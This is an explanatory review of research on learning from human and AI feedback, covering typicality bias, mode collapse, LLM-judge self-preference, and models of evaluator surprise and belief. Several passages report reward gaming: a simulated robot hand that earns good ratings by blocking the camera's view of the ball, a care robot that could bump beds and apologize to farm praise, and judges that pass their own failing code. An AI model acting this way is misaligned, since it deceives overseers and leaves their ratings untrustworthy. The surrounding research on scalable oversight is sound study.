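Suppose the care robot has a chat screen. When it stops over the mismatched label, the nurse types, "Why did you do that?"

She may be confused because she hasn't noticed the two names, in which case the robot should explain. She may have noticed them and be curious about how the robot checks labels, so nothing needs to change. Or she may already know that the hospital numbers match and be complaining. Her next message would probably show which. "Oh, I missed the surname" suggests confusion, "Does it check dates of birth too?" suggests curiosity, and "He got married, and he's in pain" is an objection with reasons. But the method in *WILDREWARD* classifies the message straight after the answer without using the later one that explains it.

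The nurse's question has no clear positive or negative cue, so under the stated rule it would be labeled neutral and discarded. Under the exception, it could count for or against the robot, depending on how the language model rated the stop. By contrast, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats asking for information missing from an answer as a kind of negative feedback. Under that scheme, the nurse's question would probably count against the robot, even if she was only curious.

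Even trained readers disagree about such messages. Two of the researchers labeled the same conversations, and their agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.74 when labeling feedback as positive, negative or absent, but 0.60 when they also had to name the kind of negative feedback. The language model GPT-4o mini chose the right detailed label for 49 percent of messages in fully labeled conversations.

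Liu, Zhang and Choi found that praise was also unreliable, because users sometimes praised a chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests, or to encourage it to do something harmful. They also used the content of complaints to write better answers for training. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones, and they concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

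Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest. They asked language models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, a larger model fixed 89 percent of the problems with feedback and 70 percent without it, while a smaller model fixed 53 percent with feedback and 26 percent without it. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller. Researchers who rely on such judges could easily conclude that feedback doesn't help.

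Liu, Zhang and Choi's own results are consistent with this. In one comparison, a reward model scored answers written with the user's feedback above answers written from scratch 19 percent of the time when it was not given the feedback, and 48 percent of the time when it was. The figures for fixed problems are less certain, because another language model judged which problems were fixed, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. Agreement was much better on answers that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, and feedback still helped both models there.

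Before running the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that should not apply to everyone who asks the same question, which left only 47.9 percent of the cases. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The chatbot can use that reply to revise the recipe for this user, but the reply does not show that a recipe with cheese was a bad answer.

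The two papers are easier to reconcile if we separate the words of a reply from its score. A model that reads "it should be vegan" can act on it, but a reward model given only a low score may learn to score cheese lower.

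## Do human raters and reward models mark down the unfamiliar?

The care robot's designers could stop guessing what frowns and chat messages mean and ask the nurses to rate the robot. But people may mark something down for being unfamiliar even when they rate it deliberately, and a reward model trained on their ratings would then do the same. Researchers have mostly studied this with written answers, because they can use a language model to measure how predictable a text is.

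Researchers usually use a base model to measure how predictable an answer is. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer a probability based on the text before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens makes long and short answers easier to compare. A higher average means a more predictable answer.

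### Why people might prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to rate familiar, predictable text higher when its quality is otherwise equal. The paper bases this on findings from psychology. One is the mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. People come to like things more just by seeing them repeatedly, even nonsense words. Another concerns processing fluency, or how easily people take something in. People tend to find easy material more pleasant and believable, and may trust a statement slightly more when its print is easy to read. The paper also cites evidence that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already know.

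These findings make the bias plausible, but they don't show that it affects ratings of chatbot answers. A rater usually sees an answer only once, so mere exposure could apply to its phrases and general form but not to the answer itself. A base model's predictions also reflect its training text, which may differ from what a particular rater reads. For example, a nurse sees "NBM" ("nil by mouth") above beds every day. A base model might assign the abbreviation a low probability on the robot's screen, though she would find it more familiar than a full sentence.

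### Estimating the bias

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer *y* to a request *x* as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the answer does its job, π(*y* | *x*) is its probability under the base model, and α is the weight that raters give to predictability. The noise term ε depends only on the request, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same request. If α is positive, raters prefer the more predictable of two equally useful answers.

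To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that had equal correctness ratings, and the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured predictability with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5. The standard error was about 0.07 in both cases, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

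Suppose two equally correct answers differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token. With α at 0.57, the more predictable one scores 0.285 points higher, and raters should prefer it about 57 percent of the time. In the HelpSteer pairs, an answer one standard deviation above average in relative predictability was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than one a standard deviation below. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was 0.46 with one base model and 0.49 with the other.

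They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and used five base models to measure how predictable each answer was. The preferred answer was the more probable one about 54 to 62 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and the better answers may simply have been more predictable. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, the preferences came from GPT-4, not people.

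### How a mild preference could narrow a model's answers

In the earlier ward example, the best policy gave each action a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/τ), where τ was the penalty for straying from the starting behavior. Zhang and colleagues call the penalty β. Putting their reward into the formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β) × e^((α/β) log π(y | x))

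where π* is the trained model. The last factor equals π(*y* | *x*)^(α/β), so the base probability now appears twice, and the two powers combine:

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6. Suppose the base model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and an equally good one 40 percent of the time. Since 0.6⁶ is about 0.047 and 0.4⁶ is about 0.004, the trained model gives the first answer about 92 percent of the time. With a stronger penalty, where β is 1, it would give the first answer about 65 percent of the time.

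When many answers are equally good, as with jokes, the most typical ones can crowd out the rest. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model answered five requests for a car joke with the same one, about a car that got a flat tire by running over a fork in the road. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

But the estimates of α don't fit directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the average is one hundredth of the total, so the exponent would be 1 + 0.5/(100 × 0.1), or 1.05, and the 60 to 40 split would hardly change.

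Even so, the bias could strongly affect which kind of answer a model gives. Suppose the base model's answers are all equally good, but half are conventional and half are unusual. If the conventional ones have an average log-probability 0.4 higher per token, training multiplies the odds of a conventional answer by e^(0.5 × 0.4/0.1), or about 7.4. The trained model would give a conventional answer 88 percent of the time. The estimates therefore suggest a shift toward conventional writing, but not that a model will settle on the single most probable text.

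### Equally correct answers can differ in value

All of this assumes that α measures a bias. The two answers in each HelpSteer pair were rated equally correct, but one could still be more useful. Suppose the care robot can display either of two correct messages, "Name on label doesn't match wristband. Please check" or "Dispensing suspended owing to nominal discordance." The nurse would find the first more helpful, and it would probably be more predictable to a base model. Her choice would push α up, but she has a good reason to prefer a message she can understand at a glance.

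Easy reading helps someone in a hurry, so preferring fluent text is not always a mistake. That preference is harder to defend when the reader wants something original, such as a poem. Zhang and colleagues adjusted only for correctness. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, and adjusting for those scores would have ruled out some of the other explanations.

Improbable text is also often bad. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found this when they tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. First they raised the temperature of Zephyr, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, so that it chose improbable tokens more often. In one of the resulting stories, a character's map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, but a paragraph later somebody must have erased it. The two researchers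 scored four of these stories and four ordinary ones for coherence, without knowing which were which. The high-temperature stories got 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while the ordinary ones all got 5.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Across both methods, they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. The sample is tiny, with only two raters, and they had chosen four of the pairs for their large differences. Raters could also prefer predictable stories without caring about predictability, if less predictable stories contradict themselves more often.

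### Variety lost before anyone compares answers

Even if raters have a typicality bias, it may not be the main reason that trained models give such similar answers. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They later train it on comparisons between answers, for example with direct preference optimization. If human preferences caused most of this similarity, most of it should arise at the later stage.

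*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed in meaning at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. "Think" models reason at length before answering, while "Instruct" models answer directly.

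| Training stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimization | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| **Variety remaining** | **38%** | **34%** |

In both models, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest single loss of variety. Olmo 3 models that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent of their variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise found that models gave less varied answers when developers fine-tuned them on more examples. Nik Khah and Bahreini observed the same pattern in stories. They used a base model from another family to measure surprise per token. By that measure, Zephyr's stories were 24.9 percent less surprising than those of its own base model after supervised fine-tuning, and 24.0 percent less surprising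 after preference training. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2 and 7.0 percent.

These results count against the idea that comparisons between answers cause most of the narrowing, but they don't rule out human taste as a cause. The Think model's examples came from two other language models, and some of the Instruct model's examples came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human ratings. Those examples could have passed on a preference for typical text. The preference stages don't isolate human taste either, because GPT models judged some of the Instruct model's comparisons and Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labeled.

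Some of the drop in variety was also an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on a set of programming problems, 38 percent of the drop remained, so most of it came from removing mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent of the drop remained.

Zhang and colleagues found that a different prompt can restore some of the variety a model loses in training. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, it increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly, and restored about two-thirds of the base model's variety. So training had made unusual answers rare, but the model could still produce them. The result doesn't show why they became rare, since the method could work equally well if supervised fine-tuning was responsible. The method works better with larger models.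 When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for a story with a probability below 10 percent, its stories became, if anything, slightly more predictable.

### Do model judges prefer predictable text?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so if these judges prefer the familiar, both training and test results could be affected. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) described an early version of this problem, which they called familiar knowledge bias. When a request involved a common saying or a well-known fact, judges tended to choose the answer with more familiar text over the one that followed the request exactly.

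Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that familiarity could also explain why some models favor their own writing. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had also compared. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 picked the same one 94.5 percent of the time, but when they preferred the other chatbot's answer, it did so only 42.5 percent of the time.

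Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprise per token, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. Four of the six models they tested favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and to about the same extent whether or not the models had written them. A model usually finds its own writing predictable, so a general preference for predictable text could look like self-preference. The researchers could not test this for GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference, because they had no access to its token probabilities.

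Later work suggests that familiarity may be only part of the explanation. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges criteria that a computer could check, such as whether a program passed a test. On the programming tests, 10 of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often. Self-preference was also related to how well a judge could recognize its own answers, so recognition may also matter. Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate, because a model may recognize its own writing partly by how predictable it is.

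The judge in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also favored more predictable answers, but the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for at most about 16 percent of the variation in the judge's preferences. For the same difference in predictability, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

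Familiarity could do more harm in creative writing, where readers often want to be surprised. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by language models. The raters, who included people and a language model, didn't know who had written each story. The table shows average scores out of 5 for four of the 11 qualities they rated.

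| Quality | People rating human stories | People rating AI stories | Model rating human stories | Model rating AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The model gave AI stories reliably higher scores than human-written ones on all 11 qualities, while people did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. The model's surprise scores for the human-written stories were almost uncorrelated with how surprising people found them (the rank correlation was 0.01).

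The model even tended to give lower scores for surprise, originality and novelty to stories it found harder to predict. People's ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, but none of the correlations was stronger than −0.23. AI stories may differ from human ones in many ways besides predictability, such as polish, so these correlations don't show that predictability itself raised the model's scores.

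### Training the writer and the judge

If learning from preferences makes models favor predictable text, they should favor it more as training proceeds. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by using the OLMo-2 and Zephyr models from each training stage as judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by models in the other family. The researchers measured the probability that the judge gave to "A" or "B" as the better story, and averaged over both orders of presentation. They didn't ask for a written verdict because base models often can't follow instructions.

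In the average pair that OLMo-2 judged, the stories differed by 0.4 in surprise per token. For that difference, after allowing for length, the base model was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose the more predictable story, and the fully trained model was about 2.8 points more likely. Zephyr's judges leaned slightly toward the less predictable story. Training made both families' own stories 7 to 25 percent less surprising per token, but no trained judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by a full percentage point.

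The true increase could be larger, since the study used only ten writing prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that it could be up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the most unequal pairs. Each pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so a preference for one stage's style could have hidden a change in the preference for predictability. The judges were small models, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones developers now use.

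These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people rather than with earlier versions of the same models. A judge may favor predictable text more than people do because it first learned to predict text, with later training adding little to that preference.

The same experiment also produced a failure in the opposite direction. As a check, the researchers asked the judges to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge usually chose the real story when asked which was better, but when asked which was more creative, Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treated "creative" as "unusual". A designer who asks judges to reward creativity to correct for typicality bias could therefore end up rewarding incoherent text.

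### A typical image that is wrong

Familiarity is hard to vary in text without also changing quality. It is easier to vary in images, because a picture can show a familiar subject and still have a checkable detail wrong. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, created pairs of images in which the less typical one was correct. For example, the request might be for an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch in the background. One image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong.

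The researchers asked people which image better matched the request and compared their choices with scores from several automatic measures. CLIPScore measures how closely an image matches a text, while PickScore and ImageReward are reward models trained on human preferences. The table shows how often each measure scored the correct image higher.

| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
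| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A measure that couldn't detect the wrong detail and didn't favor typical subjects would be right about half the time. CLIPScore and PickScore were right much less often, so something about the typical images raised the scores they gave. The results for ImageReward and GPT-5 are harder to interpret. They may have missed the details, or detected them in some pairs and favored the typical subject in others. Roy and colleagues also counted ties as failures, which would lower the accuracy of any evaluator that often rated both images equally.

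PickScore may still reflect human taste despite this result, because its training data recorded which images people liked, while the people in this study judged which image matched the request. Someone could recognize the cockroach picture as correct and still prefer to look at the cat. But a developer who used PickScore to check whether images followed instructions would often reward the wrong image. For pictures of people, "typical" meant matching common associations between social groups and qualities such as wealth or intellect, so the same error could reward stereotypes.

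### Novel research proposals

Expert human evaluators outside AI may also penalize novelty. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau et al., 2016) studied how researchers scored research proposals. More novel proposals scored lower, by an amount comparable to a point or more on a 10-point scale. The penalty came from the most novel proposals. Among proposals with little novelty, slightly more novelty raised the score.

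Mere exposure alone can't explain this pattern, since it would predict the highest scores for the least novel proposals. The pattern is closer to Benjamin Gold and colleagues' finding that listeners liked moderately predictable music best. The evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, although they presumably knew that work best. Familiarity with a subject may make experts more critical because they notice more weaknesses in work they understand well.

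Boudreau and colleagues report that their checks nearly ruled out the possibility that hidden differences between the proposals explained the lower scores. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the evaluators were wrong. A very novel project may be less likely to work because nobody has tried its methods, and a careful evaluator could reasonably take off points for that. A funder who wants a few large successes might still prefer it to a safer project with a higher score.

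## Can a model of feedback separate expectation from value?

When people give an unfamiliar action a low score, they may think it was bad, or it may only have surprised them. Engineers can try to separate the two with a model of feedback, which is an assumption about how a person's reaction depends on what happened and on what they expected. Here is a deliberately simple one, made up for illustration:

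feedback = value − 0.5 × surprise

Value is how good or bad the nurse would think the action if she had fully expected it. Surprise is measured in bits. Suppose stopping over a mismatched label has a value of +1, but the nurse thought the robot had a one in 16 chance of doing it, so her surprise is 4 bits. That surprise lowers her feedback by 2, so her feedback is 1 − 2 = −1. Leaving medicine unattended has a value of −1, and the robot does it every day, so she isn't surprised and her feedback is also −1.

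A machine that receives only these scores can't tell the good action from the bad one. A score of −1 could also come from an action with a value of 0 and 2 bits of surprise, or from one with a value of 3 and 8 bits. The typicality equation for written answers has the same form, so it has the same problem.

If the designers can measure her surprise, they can add half of it back to each score and recover the values. If they can't, they can let her get used to both actions and ask again.

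| Action | Value | Surprise at first | Feedback at first | Feedback once familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping over a mismatched label | +1 | 4 bits | −1 | +1 |
| Leaving medicine unattended | −1 | 0 bits | −1 | −1 |

Designers who don't know the weight on surprise can also estimate it from the familiar scores. The score for stopping rose by 2 as surprise fell by 4 bits, which gives a weight of 0.5 per bit. But this assumes that the nurse valued the stop the same throughout. If she saw no point in it at first and valued it at 0, the true weight was 0.25 per bit, and the rest of the rise came from her learning what the stop was for.

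Giving surprise the wrong weight can hide real mistakes. Suppose the robot gives a dose to the wrong patient for the first time. The mistake has a value of −2 and 4 bits of surprise, and the true weight is 0.5, so the nurse's feedback is −4. Designers who assume a weight of 1 would add back 4 and conclude that the mistake was harmless. The formula may also be wrong, since surprise often makes good news more pleasant once people understand it. Adding back points for surprise would then raise a score that was already too high.

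Feedback can be ambiguous even when surprise plays no part. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can fail to determine what people value. For example, if the shortest route through a ward is also the quietest, nurses who prefer it may care about speed or about noise. Their feedback on a second ward, where the shortest route is noisy, would show which. In experiments, a method that chose informative environments before asking for feedback did better in new environments than one that spread the same number of questions evenly. But Larian and colleagues assume that people's choices reflect what they value, apart from random error. If nurses marked down every unfamiliar route, the method would treat that as part of what the nurses value.

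### Judging a learner by its own record

People also judge an action by what they expect of the one who did it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. In the first two rounds, bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a long way around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long way around.

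After each step, people gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50, ranging from punishments such as scolding to rewards such as treats. Every dog took the same first step in the third round, but the average feedback was 9.8 for dogs that had been bad earlier, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good. Only the difference between the bad dogs and the other two groups was statistically reliable.

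Surprise alone can't explain these scores. The long way around was a change for the bad and good dogs but routine for the alright ones. The formula above therefore predicts the highest score for the alright dogs, but they got the lowest. People rewarded an unexpected step when it was an improvement, so a model of their feedback must account for whether the action was better or worse than expected.

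MacGlashan and colleagues therefore compare feedback to a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = Q − V

*Q* is the value of taking an action and then carrying on as the learner usually does. *V* is the average of *Q* over the learner's possible actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. The advantage, *Q* − *V*, resembles a signed prediction error in which the learner's usual performance is the expectation.

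Suppose a delivery robot can bring a dose on time (worth 10), bring it late but safely (worth 6) or abandon it in the corridor (worth 0). A novice robot abandons the dose 80 percent of the time and is late the other 20 percent, so it averages 1.2. A skilled robot is on time 90 percent of the time and late the other 10 percent, so it averages 9.6.

| Action | Value | Feedback to the novice | Feedback to the skilled robot |
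|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 | +8.8 | +0.4 |
| Late but safe | 6 | +4.8 | −3.6 |
| Abandoned | 0 | −1.2 | −9.6 |

A late delivery is acceptable from either robot, but the nurses praise the novice for it and criticize the skilled robot. If an engineer combined the feedback on both robots and treated it as a measure of value, the novice's abandoned dose, at −1.2, would rank above the skilled robot's late delivery, at −3.6. Comparing actions by the same robot at the same stage is safer, because the gaps within each column match the gaps in value.

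The table also shows praise for the best action shrinking from 8.8 to 0.4 as the learner improves. COACH, a learning method designed by MacGlashan and colleagues, can cope with this because it uses feedback directly to make a recent action more or less likely, so even slight praise reinforces a good action. An earlier method, TAMER, instead treats feedback as an estimate of the action's value, regardless of what the learner usually does.

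In one demonstration, a trainer gave a robot running TAMER many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because the small reward had lowered the value it estimated for staying still below the value it estimated for moving.

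The advantage doesn't fully explain the dog experiment. An alright dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it feedback of −18.3. Their task was to teach the fastest permitted route, so they may have compared the dog with that goal as well as with its past behavior. Trainers also must guess a learner's usual behavior from what they have seen. A nurse who saw only the robot's worst week may praise a delivery that her colleague criticizes.

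Designers may not know which kind of feedback they are getting. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analyzed the COACH algorithm in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They considered three kinds of feedback: whether an action was the right one, its immediate reward, and its advantage. They found that COACH can perform poorly with all three, and proved that a modified version converges with each. The proof doesn't cover a trainer who also gives lower scores when surprised.

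### Is praise a payoff or a message?

A machine could try to collect as much praise as possible, or treat praise as information about which actions are right. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested which of these learners people have in mind when they teach.

The two kinds of learner behave differently when repeating a loop brings more praise. In the experiments, people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Suppose someone praises each step along the path and scolds each step in the garden, and the praise outweighs the scolding. A dog that maximizes praise might reach the door, cut back through the garden and walk up the path again. A dog that treats feedback as information would just go to the house.

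In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves by different dogs on a scale from −1 to +1. Six of the moves formed a loop through the garden and back along the path. The ratings for these six moves added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Most people also thought that dogs care about later praise, since 92 percent said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

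In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The loop still received +0.67 on average, and 24 people gave it a positive total. Trainers also gave less praise for correct steps as the dog improved, as the advantage would predict.

Most people therefore gave feedback that a praise-maximizing learner could exploit. If nurses give the care robot +1 for apologizing and −0.5 for bumping into a bed, it could gain half a point each time it deliberately bumps into a bed and then apologizes.

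But people did not always use feedback to indicate whether a move was correct. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 17 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, seemingly to tell it where it was allowed to be. A learner that took their praise to mean "that was the right move" could learn to walk away from the house.

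Treating feedback as a message also assumes that the person meant to send one. The people in these experiments knew they were teaching, but a nurse who frowns because a robot startled her may not be trying to tell it anything.

### Surprising someone on purpose

People sometimes break an expectation to communicate. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game for pairs of players who could not speak. One player, the Sender, moved a token across a grid to her own goal. The other player, the Receiver, had a different goal that only the Sender could see, and the Sender had to reveal it through her path. The two samples had 58 and 62 people, and each pair played 120 rounds.

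Senders most often stepped off the direct route into the Receiver's goal square, stepped back out and went on to their own goal. Receivers understood this 87 percent of the time in one sample and 88 percent in the other. When Senders passed through the square on their way, Receivers understood 42 and 29 percent of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Senders passed through more often when the Receiver's goal lay on the direct route, and those rounds were harder.

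Buidze and colleagues explained the Senders' choices with a model in which people expect a moving token to keep going straight, expect a turn less, and expect a reversal least. In the model, the Sender makes surprising moves to point out the Receiver's goal, then takes the shortest path to her own. The model produced paths much like the ones people chose. When a move was more surprising under the model, Receivers' pupils were wider and activity was stronger at electrodes over the front and center of the scalp.

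In this game, the most surprising moves were often the most useful. A machine that subtracted points for surprise would penalize the Sender for the step that helped her partner. The care robot could also use a surprising movement as a signal, by swinging its arm toward the label before it stops. That would work only if the nurse knew how the arm usually moves, because otherwise she might think the swing was normal.

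### Inferring beliefs and desires from two expressions

A person's expression before an event can help explain their expression afterward. If the nurse looks pleased as the robot approaches and displeased when it stops, she probably wanted the medicine and expected to get it. If she looked displeased from the start, she may have expected the robot to stop.

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review, calls this kind of reasoning "reverse appraisal" in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* and writes it as

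P(belief, desire | reaction, outcome) ∝ P(reaction | belief, desire, outcome) × P(belief, desire)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each combination of belief and desire, an observer multiplies how likely the combination was beforehand by how likely the reaction would be if the person had that belief and desire, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the nurse is equally likely to want a handover or a stop, and equally likely to expect either. Her face matches her feelings 80 percent of the time. She looks pleased before the robot stops and displeased afterward.

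| She wanted | She expected | Probability from the later face | Probability from both faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handover | A handover | 40% | 64% |
| A handover | A stop | 40% | 16% |
| A stop | A handover | 10% | 4% |
| A stop | A stop | 10% | 16% |

The later face suggests that she wanted a handover but gives no information about what she expected. Given both faces, the probability that she expected a handover rises from 50 to 68 percent.

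Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, found that people reason in much the same way. In their story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She may want him to live or die, and she may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. The 52 people who saw only her expression after she learned John's fate could usually tell what she had wanted but not what she had believed. Another 57 people, who also saw her expression before she learned it, could usually tell both.

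People relied on whether Grace's expression changed from positive to negative or the reverse. They made little use of surprise in her face, even though a separate group could see it. In Wu, Baker and colleagues' *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, children averaging almost six years old also used changes between positive and negative expressions but didn't take a surprised face as a sign that someone had been wrong.

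The Bayesian model's predictions closely matched adults' judgments, with correlations of at least 0.95. But the researchers had designed most of the photographs to fit Grace's supposed beliefs and desires, so the result shows how people interpret clear expressions without measuring how often real faces are that clear. People talking to the recipe robot, for example, often noticed its mistakes without showing it.

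The inference also fails if the machine is wrong about how people's expressions change. Suppose surprise makes people look briefly displeased, so that a nurse who wanted a stop but expected a handover looks displeased 70 percent of the time instead of 20. Given her later face, the chance that she wanted a handover should then be only 64 percent, but a machine using the old figure would still calculate 80 percent.

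People's actions can mislead observers too. In another story, Grace puts an unlabeled powder in John's coffee. In one version, she wants him to live but believes the powder is poison, which makes little sense unless someone is forcing her. When John lives and she looks happy and surprised, people conclude that she thought it was sugar. Wu and colleagues found that people made this kind of mistake even when they saw her expression both before and after the outcome. The Bayesian model reproduced their judgments, so a model can match human observers and still be wrong about the person being observed.

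Even a correct inference about what the nurse wanted would not show what she thought was right. More detailed models may help. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* models people's predictions of 20 emotions in players of a game called Split or Steal. But it predicts emotions from events, and a machine on the ward would have to work in the opposite direction.

### What the evaluator thinks happened

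People can also misjudge what a machine did. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rated it well when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that a machine should apply feedback to what the evaluator believes it did, not to what it actually did. If the machine knew that people thought the hand was holding the ball, it could learn that they like grasping instead of concluding that they like a hand in front of a ball.

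In their model, an evaluator cares about certain features of behavior and gives each a weight:

feedback = the sum of (weight × how much of the feature she believes was present)

true value = the sum of (weight × how much of the feature was actually present)

Suppose a code reviewer gives working code a weight of +1 and a security flaw a weight of −5. A program that works but has a flaw is worth −4 to her, but if she misses the flaw, she rates it +1. A model that assumes she saw the flaw will infer from her rating that flaws don't matter, while one that accounts for her missing it will infer only that she likes working code.

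That machine still can't determine how she values flaws. If she never notices one, her scores fit any weight for flaws, even a positive one. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of all differences in true value that would leave her feedback unchanged. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the machine can reproduce every combination of features that could actually occur by adding and subtracting combinations she believes she has seen.

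This can work even if she misses some flaws. Suppose she gives another working program −4 because she notices a flaw in it. The machine can subtract the +1 for working code and calculate that a flaw counts for −5. It can then correct her score for the program whose flaw she missed.

In practice, nobody can list everything an evaluator cares about or believes. Lang and Forré show that designers could instead use a broader model, provided it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking the broader model's features from a large AI model's internal representations. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, designers might tell the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it.

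They haven't tested this, and they consider the imitation of people's beliefs its most speculative part. An AI model told to think like a person might give the person's answer but still represent internally a flaw the person missed. It would then treat the evaluator's approval as approval of the flaw. The proofs also assume that value is a weighted sum of features and that people can give exact scores, but in practice people often only choose between two options.

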